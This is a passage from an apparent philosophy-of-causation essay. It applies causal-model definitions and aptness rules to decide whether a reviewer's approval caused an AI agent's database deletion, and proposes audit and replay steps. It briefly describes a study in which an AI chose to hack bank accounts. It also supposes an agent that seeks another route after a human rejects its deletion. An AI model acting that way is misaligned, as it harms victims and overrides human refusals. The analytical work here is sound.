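Without a ranking, the approval is a cause because we can hold B at 0 and set H to 0. This gives the situation (0, 1, 0, 0), in which there is no approval, the rule covers the deletion, and the deletion still doesn't run. But the equation for B gives 1 when H = 0 and R = 1. If the model respects that equation, this witness no longer counts. H has no other witness by itself, since the rule runs the deletion unless we hold B at 0.

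R has no witness by itself either, because changing it does nothing while H = 1. If we set both H and R to 0, the equation makes B equal 0 too, giving (0, 0, 0, 0). If this result is at least as normal as what happened, the pair H = 1 and R = 1 is a cause, and the approval is only part of it. If approvals and the rule are both so routine that this witness is also too abnormal, neither the approval nor the rule is part of a cause.

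So the approval-first model gives the same verdict as the plain model, even though a log might show that the click triggered the deletion at 14:03 and that the timer never fired. The verdict is even worse in the case with two possible reviewers. The first reviewer's approval counted as a cause because we could hold the backup reviewer's silence fixed, but under the model's equations the backup would have spoken up without the first approval. If we have to follow the backup's equation, the first approval isn't even part of a cause.

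More generally, in any conservative extension that satisfies Halpern's two assumptions, every new variable in a witness the ranking allows must have the value its equation gives. The changes to the old variables therefore produce the same situation without freezing or changing any new ones, so the witness is already available in the smaller model. Every witness in the smaller model also remains available in the larger one. Under the modified definition, the two models must therefore agree about every cause of an outcome described in the old variables.

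This prevents verdicts from alternating endlessly as variables are added, including verdicts on whether an event is part of a cause. It also prevents an approval from counting as a cause of an unrelated backup just because someone added a variable N = not H, since the witness requires both H and N to be 0. But it excludes the legitimate timer variable along with N. If adding a variable can never change a verdict, there is no point in adding one to record whether the click or the timer started the deletion.

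### Choosing a ranking to get an answer

A modeller can avoid this result by deciding that a timer failure isn't so abnormal. Halpern does much the same for Suzy, and Rosenberg and Glymour object. In his 2016 book, Halpern considers treating it as abnormal for Billy to throw and miss when Suzy doesn't throw. Suzy's throw would then be only part of a cause, a result he calls inappropriate. He says this situation "does not seem so abnormal", even if it is abnormal for Billy to miss when we presume he is accurate.

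Rosenberg and Glymour compare this to the argument "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p." Billy's accuracy makes the story difficult, so it is odd to treat a miss as fairly normal when the definition needs one. Halpern extends his reply to a version where Billy is a rock-throwing machine, saying that its misses may be unlikely but not all that abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour ask how unlikely something has to be before it counts as abnormal. A two-minute timer resembles the machine, and we would still need an answer to their question even if we knew exactly how often the timer failed.

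Rosenberg and Glymour also criticise the way Halpern changes his account when a new example causes trouble. One later proposal prefers the witness with the smallest change from what happened, measured partly by the number of interventions. Freezing a variable at its actual value then counts against a witness, although such freezing was the central idea of the modified definition. They say that all the versions with normality fail in Suzy's case, which the modified definition handles correctly without a ranking. They describe the resulting account as a set of ad hoc corrections.

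Halpern and Hitchcock answer the broader complaint that rankings make causation subjective. They accept that a ranking can make judgments of actual causation vague and dependent on values and social rules, but it doesn't change the equations, which they consider objective. They also think a lawyer must give reasons for a ranking, just as for a choice of variables.

Rankings also allow finer distinctions than the choice between endogenous and exogenous variables. In the Republican district where Jack and Jill both stay at home, Halpern can rank voting Democrat as highly abnormal for Jack but not for Jill, instead of treating their preferences as fixed. Only Jill's absence is then a cause of the Republican victory. A modeller could also rank the removal of a standing rule as more abnormal the longer the rule had been in force, without choosing a date when the rule became part of the background.

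This is a good argument for letting people dispute rankings, but it doesn't answer the charge about Suzy. In that case, the main reason to call Billy's miss fairly normal seems to be that the definition otherwise gives the wrong result. The owner's lawyer would need a better reason to say the same about the timer.

### How people judge causes

One possible reason to use a ranking is that it matches how people ordinarily judge causes. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose describe a widely endorsed requirement that a theory of actual causation agree with what untrained people say about particular cases. They examine the 2005 definition and two theories that use normality.

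Halpern and Hitchcock rely on an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser about a philosophy department's pens. Administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take pens from the desk too. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

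In the model, the problem occurs only if both people take a pen, so each act is a but-for cause and the equations can't explain why people judge the two acts differently. Ranking situations by how normal they are can explain it. If the professor had not taken a pen, he would have been following the department's rule, whereas an assistant who didn't take one would have been departing from ordinary practice. An action that needs two approvals has the same equation, so if people judge approvals as they judge taking pens, they will blame a reviewer who broke the policy more readily than one who followed it.

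When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the professor averaged 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. The difference was statistically significant but less than half as large as in the original, and the professor's score was barely above the midpoint. When the researchers changed the story so that professors could also take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's conduct was the same in both stories, so the change supports the idea behind graded causation that people compare candidates with each other.

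These results show which cause people pick out, but philosophers disagree about whether the others are any less real. John Stuart Mill thought we had no right to call one condition the cause and exclude the rest, and David Lewis called such choices "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock think the equations should treat causes equally, but they see selecting among causes as part of the point of the concept of actual causation.

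Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave online participants from Britain and the United States stories about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. In the first study, the user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to do it by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants gave the AI an average causal score of 80.4 and the user a score of 42.2. They also blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 against 45).

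The second study varied who chose the goal and the method, with just over 50 participants in each condition.

| Who decided what | AI's causal score | User's causal score |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48 |

Carro and Lagnado think the AI's autonomy explains much of this pattern. When the user specified everything, participants may have seen the AI as a tool, even though it carried out the theft. In that condition, they considered the user more of a cause than the AI, although they didn't think the loss would have been significantly more likely without one than without the other. As with the pens, their causal judgments didn't simply follow their judgments about what would have happened otherwise.

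Norms could explain the scores about as well as autonomy. The user's score was highest in the first condition, the only one in which the user did something wrong, by ordering the hacking. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as the method gave it much more autonomy, but its causal score hardly changed. But norms can't be the whole explanation, because when Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI even when both performed the same action. In another experiment, participants rated the developer as highly causal, and including the developer lowered the user's score but not the AI's.

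In the two studies with these scores, the user gave the AI a goal or an instruction but didn't approve a specific action the AI had proposed. The user in the first condition chose the method, while the other user only asked for money. A person who approves an AI's plan to hack a bank is between the two, because they accept a method the AI chose. If norms matter as much as the pen study suggests, a user who knowingly approved the hacking should get a score closer to 82 than to 50.9, though a user who clicked "yes" without reading the plan might not.

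## Rules for deciding which models are acceptable

The two lawyers can't use people's ratings of causes to decide which model of the 14:03 deletion to use. Each lawyer can pick the variables, ranges and rankings that suit their client, so a court needs a reason to reject a model besides disliking its result. Philosophers call a model *apt*, or acceptable, when it is fit for judging what caused what. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions for aptness. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, sorts the proposed conditions into a few that everyone in the field accepts and several that remain in dispute.

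### True equations and separate settings

Everyone agrees that an acceptable model must be accurate. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, divides accuracy into three requirements. The variables must stand for suitable things, the starting values must be the actual ones, and what the equations imply about alternatives must be true. If H = 0 means "no answer", the third requirement rules out E = H, the model that leaves out the standing rule.

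Suitability requires that a single variable's values exclude one another and cover the possibilities. It also requires that any two variables stand for distinct things, so that neither follows from the other by logic or meaning and neither is part of the other. Halpern and Hitchcock give a practical reason. Suppose one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly. The equations would then cover a case where she says it loudly without saying it, which makes no sense and which no intervention could produce. The philosopher James Woodward and others ask for *independent manipulability*, meaning that every combination of the variables' values must be possible.

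Whether the approval-first model is acceptable depends on this requirement. Its witness is a situation with no approval, a rule in force and B = 0. If B is just shorthand for "H is 0 and R is 1", that situation is a contradiction, so B fails and we are back to the plain model. But if B means that the timer fires at 14:05, B passes, because an engineer can create the witness by disconnecting the timer and leaving a request unanswered.

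"The timer fires" is an acceptable description of B, because a timer can fire after someone has already approved, and it can fire when the database is locked and nothing gets deleted. Describing B as "the rule alone triggered the deletion" would make B = 1 incompatible with H = 1, because "alone" rules out an approval, and with E = 0, because "triggered the deletion" implies that the deletion ran.

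The rule-first model does worse in the database case. Its extra variable A also has to stand for a step. If A stands for the obvious candidate, the step that carries out an approval, the model is wrong about what happened, because A is 0 in the model but that step ran at 14:03. If A means only "there was an approval and no rule", it has the right value but is a logical compound again. So only the owner's lawyer has a model that passes. If the dispatcher instead checked the rule first and skipped the approval check, only the reviewer's lawyer would have one.

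These two requirements also rule out N = not H, the variable that made an approval count as a cause of an unrelated backup, whether N merely restates H or represents a warning light. Handfield and colleagues, whom McDonald cites, add that every direct dependence in a model must correspond to a physical process. No signal runs from the light to the backup, so this condition excludes N without a test.

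### Representing the mechanism

Accuracy can't be the only requirement, because the plain model is accurate too, yet it has no variable for whether the click or the timer led to the deletion. Halpern and Hitchcock say that anyone who wants to call one event the cause, rather than its backup, needs a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome. In court, this variable might be the side of the body where a bullet entered. In the database case, it could be the time in the log.

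The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer make a stronger demand in *Cause Without Default* (2017). According to McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, they require a model to include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. They want to use better models where others use normality rankings. Their approach is attractive if we think causation is a feature of the world. If a department's policy on pens helps determine what caused a shortage of pens, causation depends partly on what people have decided to allow. With a richer model, such as the one with a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, we don't need such a policy to identify the cause.

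By Blanchard and Schaffer's standard, the plain model is impoverished because it leaves out whether the timer fired, and the approval-first model corrects this. But the reviewer's lawyer could say that A is the essential structure and offer the rule-first model, and the word "essential" doesn't help us choose between the two. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that the idea is vague and accept that added structure won't fix every case. When a security team plants a deletion command only because a filter is on, the filter still counts as a cause of the database's survival, even after we add a variable for whether it blocked the command. They would blame the definition of causation for that result rather than the model.

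McDonald replaces "essential" with a more exact rule called *Evident Mediation*. A variable mediates between two others if it depends on the first and the second depends on it. Suppose an approval works by sending a message to the server, so that M = H and E = M or R. Once M is in the model, H drops out of the equation for E, so M *fully mediates* between H and E. With B in the model, the equation becomes E = H or B, which still contains H, so B only *partially mediates*. The rule lets modellers leave out full mediators but requires them to include every partial mediator that would keep the model accurate.

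This is because, in tests for causation, the deletion depends on the approval only if we hold the timer's silence fixed, and that silence also depends on the approval. A model without B can't represent that kind of dependence. Halpern and Hitchcock had already suggested that extra variables affect causal verdicts only when they change the pattern of paths through the model. McDonald offers Evident Mediation to make this precise.

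The rule applies to one new variable at a time, given the variables already in the model. It doesn't require endless additions to cover everything that could have stopped the deletion, such as a power cut or an earthquake. Whether the power stays on doesn't depend on the approval, so a variable for it wouldn't mediate between H and E.

It is harder to know whether someone has overlooked a partial mediator. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the model agrees with our intuitions about what caused what. She considers this a practical difficulty that doesn't affect what makes a model acceptable. The difficulty would be serious in court, where the lawyers disagree about those intuitions. The search is easier in software than in most subjects, because an engineer can read the code and list its branches.

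Even with the code in hand, the rule leaves a gap. Take the dispatcher with separate branches for "approval only", "rule only" and "both", where the full-mechanism model makes each permission a cause. If we leave out B, the equation becomes:

E = A or C or ((not H) and R)

Putting B back would remove H and R from this equation, so B is a full mediator here and Evident Mediation doesn't require it. But without B, the deletion still runs when we set H to 0, whatever else we hold fixed, so the approval is no longer a cause, though the rule still is. If we leave out A instead, the approval is a cause and the rule isn't. Each lawyer can therefore satisfy Evident Mediation with a model that leaves out the branch that would help the other side. Requiring all three branches solves this problem, but it means that full mediators are not always safe to omit.

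### Serious possibilities and stable verdicts

Woodward, Hitchcock, and Blanchard and Schaffer, among others, want models to represent only serious possibilities. This rule excludes the possibility that a wormhole could have carried a parked car to Wuhan. It also keeps some failures to act from counting as causes. If someone's plants die, the Queen of England's failure to water them is not a cause, because her watering them was never a serious possibility. Much the same reasoning applies to an employee on another continent who technically had permission to reject the deletion but had never heard of the database.

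The reviewer's options are less remote, since staying silent and clicking "reject" were both serious possibilities. The standing rule is more debatable. If it has covered every deletion for ten years and nobody has thought of changing it, R = 0 may not be a serious possibility, and then R can't be a variable. With R fixed in the background, we can still hold B at 0 and set H to 0, so the approval remains a cause, but the rule is no longer a candidate cause.

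The condition may also conflict with independent manipulability. B = 0 is a serious enough possibility because it actually happened, but a timer failing just after a reviewer has ignored a prompt may not be. The approval-first model is kept if every combination of values only has to be possible, but it might be excluded if every combination has to be a serious possibility.

McDonald notes a further choice about who decides what is serious. If the answer depends on our interests, then actual causation depends on us, although the equations may not.

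Halpern and Hitchcock also want verdicts to stay the same when detail is added to a model. They imagine an endless sequence of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict keeps changing, a lawyer can fairly object when an opponent stops at the seventh model. If the verdict stops changing, there is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled.

Under the modified definition, a "yes" about a single event always meets this condition, even if it is the false claim that an approval caused an unrelated backup. The condition is more useful for challenging a "no". The rule becomes a cause when we add A and C to the approval-first model, so we have to check whether those variables represent real steps, and in the database case they don't.

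| Rule | Who proposes it | What it excludes here |
|---|---|---|
| The equations must be true | Everyone | E = H, if H = 0 means "no answer" |
| Variables must be separately settable | Woodward; Halpern and Hitchcock | B or A as a logical compound of H and R; N as "did not approve" |
| The model must show the mechanism | Halpern and Hitchcock; Blanchard and Schaffer; McDonald | The plain model, if the timer is a real step |
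| The possibilities must be serious | Hitchcock; Woodward; Blanchard and Schaffer | Far-fetched options, and perhaps R = 0 for a long-standing rule |
| The verdict must survive added detail | Halpern and Hitchcock | The rule's "no" in the approval-first model, if A and C are real steps |

### Accurate about which possibilities?

The first row of the table has a condition attached, and McDonald argues that accuracy always has one. In her example, Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, at a factory where every red chip is scarlet. If we hold fixed what the factory makes, it is true that Alice would peck at a chip if it were red. With the same bird, chip and equation, this is false if the chip could have been any physically possible colour.

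E = H works the same way. Suppose the owner's lawyer considers only the possibilities that the reviewer approves or rejects the deletion. "Not approved" then means "rejected", and a rejection stops the deletion even with the rule in place. Both of the model's implications are true, so E = H is accurate and the approval is a but-for cause. If the reviewer might also stay silent, "not approved" includes silence, and the same model is inaccurate.

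The lawyer might defend the narrower set of possibilities by showing that this reviewer had answered every prompt within two minutes for years. The other side would reply that the organisation installed a timer because people sometimes don't answer. Testing the dispatcher wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to hold fixed.

McDonald calls such a set of background possibilities a *modal profile*. It also affects which things count as distinct. In another of her examples, one switch controls two lamps, and a single piece of copper wire can complete only one circuit at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so one variable should represent both. They need separate variables if there could have been a second piece of wire.

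So B's status in the approval-first model also depends on the modal profile. An engineer can disconnect the timer, and if we count that among the possibilities, B can be set separately. If we count only possibilities in which the timer works, H and R determine whether it fires, so B fails independent manipulability. We then have only the plain model, where the approval is just part of a cause.

Adding a variable for the timer's possible failure does not make the approval a full cause under the modified definition. Let K = 1 if the timer is jammed, so that E = H or (R and (not K)). K is actually 0, and the modified definition lets us hold it only at that value, so the deletion would still run without the approval. The approval is still part of a cause, together with either the rule or the timer's being in working order. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend a similar change for the train that reaches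 the station by either of two tracks. Because one train can't be on both tracks, they replace the variables for which track it takes with variables for whether each track is blocked. But they were using the 2005 definition, which lets us suppose that the timer had been jammed and so makes the approval a full cause. Under the modified definition, the result depends on whether the added variable records that the timer could have failed or that it didn't fire.

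### Subjective, relative or the same in every model

On most theories, an event is a cause if it counts as one in at least one acceptable model. This is sensible because a model can miss a cause when it lacks a variable, so a sparse model's result shouldn't override a better one's. In the three-branch dispatcher case, this view gives the right answer despite the gap in Evident Mediation. The approval is a cause in one lawyer's model and the rule is a cause in the other's, so both count as causes. Ned Hall instead requires an event to be a cause in every acceptable model, so on his view neither would be a cause.

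In the database case, where the approval-first model passes and the rule-first model fails, the approval is a cause on the "at least one" view. But the reviewer's lawyer can look for another acceptable model. If a deny rule was a serious possibility, adding "deny" as a value of R makes the standing rule a cause as well.

McDonald objects that the "at least one" rule counts too many things as causes. In her example, a Prince promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:20, and biscuits are available only during the same period, in a tearoom twenty minutes away at a run. If we hold these facts fixed, the Prince can't do both, so a single variable can have eating biscuits and watering the plant as its two values. Eating biscuits then counts as a cause of the plant's death.

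Approvals have the same problem. One objection to calling an approval a cause of another server's jobs was that the reviewer could both approve the deletion and unplug that server, so the two actions needed separate variables. But suppose the server room is five minutes' walk away and locks at 14:07. A reviewer who approved from their desk at 14:03 would arrive too late to unplug the server. Given those facts, approving and unplugging exclude each other, so both can be values of H. The approval is then a but-for cause of every job that ran on the other server that evening.

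McDonald's solution is to make causation itself relative to a modal profile. The approval caused those jobs relative to a profile that includes the walk and the lock, but not relative to one where the reviewer could have done both. She thinks we usually prefer profiles that hold only common facts fixed, because causal claims about them are easier to reuse elsewhere. This explains why the claim about the other server sounds wrong. She gives up the idea that one causal structure is uniquely correct, but still counts herself a realist because what causes what isn't up to us once we choose a profile.

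The approval-first verdict is therefore true relative to possibilities that include a timer failure, and the plain verdict is true relative to possibilities that don't. The rule-first model is still inaccurate, because the approval step did run, and choosing a different profile changes only what might have happened. That model would be accurate only for a different program.

Halpern and Hitchcock reach a similar position by a more practical route. They doubt that their guidelines will usually single out one set of variables, but they think the guidelines are enough to criticise bad choices. This suits a court, which can see without a complete theory of causation that one side has a timestamp and the other has a variable that doesn't refer to anything. So the owner's lawyer can justify B with the log and attack A as false. Halpern and Hitchcock's position is weaker when models include normality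 rankings. They admit that a modeller could deny any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every witness, and that this makes it harder to justify a model.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow wants what counts as a cause to depend less on the modeller. McDonald reports that one principle in his 2021 paper, *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*, is that removing an inessential variable from an acceptable model leaves an acceptable model. This is appealing because whether someone caused a deletion shouldn't depend on whether an analyst included the message between the click and the server. In the approval-first model, the approval is a cause whether or not we include that message.

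We can't use the principle to remove B, because B is only a partial mediator, so the principle doesn't require the approval-first and plain models to agree. It also doesn't cover the case where we start with the plain model, which lacks B, although McDonald presumes that Gallow would reject such a model. And it doesn't support the rule-first model, because that model has to be accurate before the principle applies.

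For the three-branch dispatcher, the answer depends on what "inessential" means. If every full mediator in McDonald's wider sense counted as inessential, we could remove B from the full-mechanism model, and the approval would no longer be a cause under the modified definition. An invariant theory therefore needs a narrower meaning of "inessential" or a different definition of causation. Gallow's theory removes one source of disagreement between the lawyers but leaves another, because it still distinguishes normal from abnormal states.

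### Defining causes without causal models

If so much trouble comes from choosing variables, one might try to define causation without causal models. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, do this by extracting the main idea of the modified definition. A is a cause of B if there is some true statement C such that, had A not happened while C still held, B would not have happened. The definition works with any theory that tells us which counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened, are true. For events φ and ψ in a model M and a state of the world s, it has three conditions:

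- AC1′: (M, s) ⊨ φ ∧ ψ.
- AC2′: Some statement τ in an allowed set is true in (M, s), and (M, s) ⊨ (¬φ ∧ τ) → ¬ψ.
- AC3′: No weaker statement in the allowed set could replace φ and still satisfy AC2′.

The arrow means "if it were the case that … then it would be the case that …". The statement τ serves the same purpose as the frozen variables. Halpern and Pass prove that, in causal models, this definition agrees with the modified one if the only statements allowed are conjunctions such as "R = 1 and B = 0".

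For the deletion, we can take τ to be "the timer did not fire". If the reviewer had not approved and the timer had not fired, the deletion would not have run, so the approval is a cause. If the allowed set contains no statement about the timer, we can still hold fixed that the rule covers the deletion, but this doesn't make the deletion depend on the approval, so the approval isn't a cause by itself. Leaving a statement out of the allowed set therefore plays the same role as leaving B out of a model.

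The word "or" causes further trouble. Halpern and Pass show that Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle if we are allowed to hold fixed the statement "Suzy's rock didn't hit or Billy's didn't". That statement is true because Billy's rock didn't hit, but holding it fixed still lets us imagine a situation in which neither rock hit. Similarly, "the approval step didn't run or the timer didn't fire" is true of the deletion, and holding it fixed makes the standing rule a cause.

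With no limit on such statements, everything that happened counts as a cause of everything else. In the example of the approval and the unrelated backup, suppose τ is "the reviewer approved or the backup did not run". τ is true because the reviewer approved. If the reviewer hadn't approved and τ still held, the backup could not have run, so the approval counts as a cause of the backup. Using τ has the same effect as adding the variable N, and Halpern and Pass have to restrict the allowed set of statements to exclude it.

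The definition also depends on what "had the reviewer not approved" means when there are several alternatives. Suppose H can be "approve", "no answer" or "reject". For causal models, Halpern and Pass count the counterfactual as true if it holds for at least one alternative value. "Had the reviewer not approved, the deletion would have run" is then true because the deletion runs if the reviewer doesn't answer. "Had the reviewer not approved, the deletion would not have run" is also true, because a rejection stops it. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this reading looks somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it partly because it gives them the agreement with the modified definition.

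The philosopher David Lewis's theory avoids the contradiction because only the situations closest to the actual one matter. The approval is a but-for cause if rejection is closer than silence, but not if silence is closer. To recover the modified definition here, Halpern and Pass allow a limited kind of "or" statement, such as "the reviewer approved or rejected". Holding that statement fixed while removing the approval leaves only rejection, which has the same effect as naming rejection as the alternative in a contrastive claim.

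Halpern and Pass think the modified definition sometimes gives the wrong answer. In their example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. The modified definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, since one of the codes would have worked. Without the limited "or", the answer depends on which code Bob would have entered if he had stayed, so his running away isn't a cause unless he knew the right one. This answer seems better for a reviewer who could have stopped a deletion only by guessing an administrator's password. But Halpern and Pass think the modified definition would arguably be right if the code had just one digit. They are considering whether to limit the use of "or" to normal alternatives, which would bring back the question of what is normal.

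Lewis's theory also allows *backtracking*, in which removing the approval changes an earlier fact. In a causal model, everything before the approval stays as it was. Suppose the organisation is relaxed about deletions, and this explains both the standing rule and the reviewer's quick approval. The closest situation without the approval might be one where the organisation is stricter and never adopted the rule. The deletion wouldn't run there, so the approval would be a but-for cause even without B. Halpern and Pass can block this by including in τ the background facts that led to the approval and the rule. They regard being able to choose whether to include such facts as a strength of their definition, since people do sometimes reason by backtracking. But an owner's lawyer who left those facts out would be blaming the approval for something that was due to the organisation's attitude to deletions.

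## Auditing a claim that an approval was a cause

Suppose the owner's lawyer now writes to the organisation that the reviewer's approval caused the deletion. Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because the approval is a cause in some models of the 14:03 deletion and not in others. An auditor has to find out which model the lawyer is using, and can then work through the claim in this order:

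1. Get the full model from whoever makes the claim, including any normality ranking.
2. Match every variable to a log entry or a branch in the code.
3. Test the equations by replaying the case on a copy of the system with the approval withheld, with a rejection, and with the rule disabled.
4. List the rival models that are also acceptable.
5. Work out the verdict in each.
6. Report how far the verdicts agree.

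The order of these steps follows from how the definition works, though this isn't an established standard. An auditor has to know what an equation's variables stand for before testing it, and has no reason to compute verdicts for models that have already failed a test.

### Getting the whole model

A complete claim includes the variables, their possible and actual values, the equations and any ranking. It should also include the witness and the version of the definition, since the 2005 version allows witnesses that the modified one doesn't. In the approval-first model, the lawyer's witness is "hold B at 0 and set H to 0". The auditor then looks for evidence outside the model.

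| Item | Meaning in the 14:03 case | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | The reviewer approved | The approval log, including whether the source was a user |
| R = 1 | The standing rule covered this deletion | The settings file as it stood at 14:03, and the code that matches rules to commands |
| B = 0 | The timer didn't fire | The timer's log, or the code that cancels it |
| E = 1 | The deletion ran | The database's own log |
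| The ranking | Which situations are less normal than what happened | Policies, contracts and failure records from before 14:03 |

The approval log may not record the rule, because the software may not check it once the click has gone through. The auditor therefore has to run the matching code on the recorded command, using the old settings file, since somebody may have edited the rule after the database disappeared. Similarly, an empty timer log supports B = 0 only if the timer would have written an entry if it had fired.

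### Replaying the deletion

An engineer can now test the equations on a copy of the database and the permission software.

| Run | Reviewer's answer | Rule | Timer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | On | Working | Runs at 14:03 |
| 2 | None | On | Working | Runs at 14:05 |
| 3 | None | Off | Working | Doesn't run |
| 4 | Reject | On | Working | Doesn't run |
| 5 | Approve | Off | Working | Runs at 14:03 |
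| 6 | None | On | Disconnected | Doesn't run |

Run 1 repeats what happened. If the copy can't reproduce that, the other runs prove little about the original system. Run 2 refutes the model E = H, which leaves out the rule, and run 4 tests whether the reject button worked. Run 6 is the evidence the lawyer would cite.

The engineer should record the intermediate steps as well as whether the deletion runs. All four models predict the same outcome in runs 1, 2, 3 and 5, which cover every combination of H and R, but the steps can still rule models out. In run 1, the engineer would see the approval step working, which rules out the rule-first model, and would find no separate branch for "approval and rule together", which rules out the full-mechanism model.

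Run 6 depends on breaking the timer on purpose. It shows what would have happened with a broken timer, but neither it nor more replays can show whether a broken timer is a serious possibility or too abnormal to count.

### Replaying an agent that behaves randomly

The permission software should do the same thing every time, but the agent may not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same task again might propose archiving the database instead of deleting it. If that happened in run 2, the missing approval would not explain the missing deletion. The engineer can avoid this by reusing the recorded command instead of letting the agent write a new one. This also fits the causal model, where setting H changes nothing that came before it.

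Randomness after the reviewer's answer is harder to deal with. An agent that meets a rejection may give up, or it may look for another way to delete the database. Suppose the engineer replays the rejection 100 times and the agent finds another way in 30 of them. The estimated probability that a rejection would have saved the database is then about 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This estimate is for cases like this one. Neither it nor the log can show what the agent would have done that afternoon after a rejection, because the reviewer didn't reject anything.

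If we put probabilities on contexts and models, as Halpern and Hitchcock suggest, the probability that the approval was a but-for cause is 70%. The probability that it was a cause may be higher. If the model has a variable for the agent's second attempt, the modified definition lets us hold that variable at its actual value, "no attempt", and a rejection then prevents the deletion in all 100 runs.

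Storing the random seed, the number that determines the agent's random choices, helps only a little. With the same seed and input, the agent should repeat itself if nobody has updated the model or changed the hardware. But replacing the approval with a rejection changes the input. The program will still produce one definite continuation, but that continuation depends partly on how the code turns random numbers into commands, which is arbitrary. Even if two programs have the same probability of issuing each command, they can turn the same random number into different commands.

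An auditor should also be cautious when interpreting a run of identical results. If the agent makes no second attempt in 20 replays, the true rate of second attempts could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Sixteen verdicts on one approval

Before anyone has looked at the code, all four models of the deletion might be right, and the two sides may disagree about the ranking as well. Suppose they are considering these options:

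- **None:** the model has no ranking.
- **Policy:** the organisation's written policy treats unanswered prompts and timer faults as ordinary events, so neither missing approvals nor broken equations count as abnormal.
- **Habit:** the reviewer approves nearly everything, so every situation without an approval is less normal than what happened.
- **Machine:** the only abnormal situations are those where an added variable breaks its equation, as when the timer should fire and doesn't.

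Each cell gives the verdict on the approval under the modified definition.

| Ranking | Plain | Approval-first | Rule-first | Full-mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Part | Cause | Neither | Cause |
| Policy | Part | Cause | Neither | Cause |
| Habit | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Machine | Part | Part | Part | Part |

The first two rows match because the policy ranking excludes no witnesses. Under the habit ranking, the approval has no witness left, since each one would have to remove the approval. Under the machine ranking, the remaining witness is the situation with neither an approval nor a rule, so the approval is part of a cause even in the rule-first model, where the rule would otherwise be a cause by itself.

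The approval is a cause in 4 cells, part of a cause in 6 and neither in 6. This doesn't mean there is a 25% chance that the approval was a cause, because nobody drew the cells at random and the totals depend on how many similar models and rankings the table includes. If we drop the policy row, which repeats the first row, the totals become 2, 5 and 5. If we instead add a column to the original table for an approval-first model with an extra variable for the message from the click to the server, they become 6, 7 and 7. More than one cell can also be right, since the plain and approval-first models can both be accurate about different sets of possibilities.

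A real probability has to come from uncertainty about a fact. In the version of the case without a timer, a dispatcher checks the two permissions in order. Suppose the deployment records leave an 80% chance that the server was running the program that checks approvals first, and a 20% chance that it was running the one that checks the rule first. With no ranking, the table's verdicts for the two programs then give an 80% chance that the approval was a cause and a 20% chance that it was neither.

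The table is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. In the database case, the log and the code rule out the rule-first and full-mechanism columns. Suppose the auditor also rejects the habit ranking because it favours careless reviewers. In all six remaining cells the approval is at least part of a cause, and in two it is a cause by itself. The two sides then need to argue only about whether the timer's failure is a possibility worth considering and, if so, whether it is too abnormal.

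### How much work a verdict takes

These models have so few variables that anyone can work out the verdicts by hand. If every variable has two values, checking a candidate cause means trying every way of freezing the variables other than that candidate and the outcome. For the approval, that takes 2 checks in the plain model, 4 in the approval-first model and 16 in the full-mechanism model. With 40 variables to freeze, it would take about a trillion checks.

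Halpern shows how hard the general task is by turning satisfiability, a famously hard problem, into a question about causes. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true.

His construction is like a master switch and a row of lamps that copy it, all currently off. An alarm sounds only if the switch is on and the pattern of lit lamps satisfies the formula. If we turn the switch on, every lamp lights except those we freeze at their actual value, off. Each choice of lamps to freeze gives a different pattern, so the switch being off is a cause of the alarm's silence exactly when some pattern satisfies the formula. A quick way to find causes would therefore let us solve satisfiability quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

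If someone claims the approval was a cause, the auditor should ask for a witness, which is quick to check. Someone who claims it wasn't a cause has to rule out every possible witness, so the auditor shouldn't accept "we didn't find one" unless the search was complete.

If the claimed cause is a set, such as the approval and the rule together, the auditor also has to check that no smaller set would do. An opponent can refute that part of the claim by producing one smaller set and its witness, but confirming it requires ruling out every smaller set. Halpern shows that the whole task is complete for a class of problems called D₁ᵖ. Another problem in this class is deciding whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network has exactly k members, which requires finding a group of k and showing that there isn't a bigger one. Under the 2005 definition, the corresponding task is in D₂ᵖ,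 where both halves of the task are probably harder.

### Signs of gerrymandering

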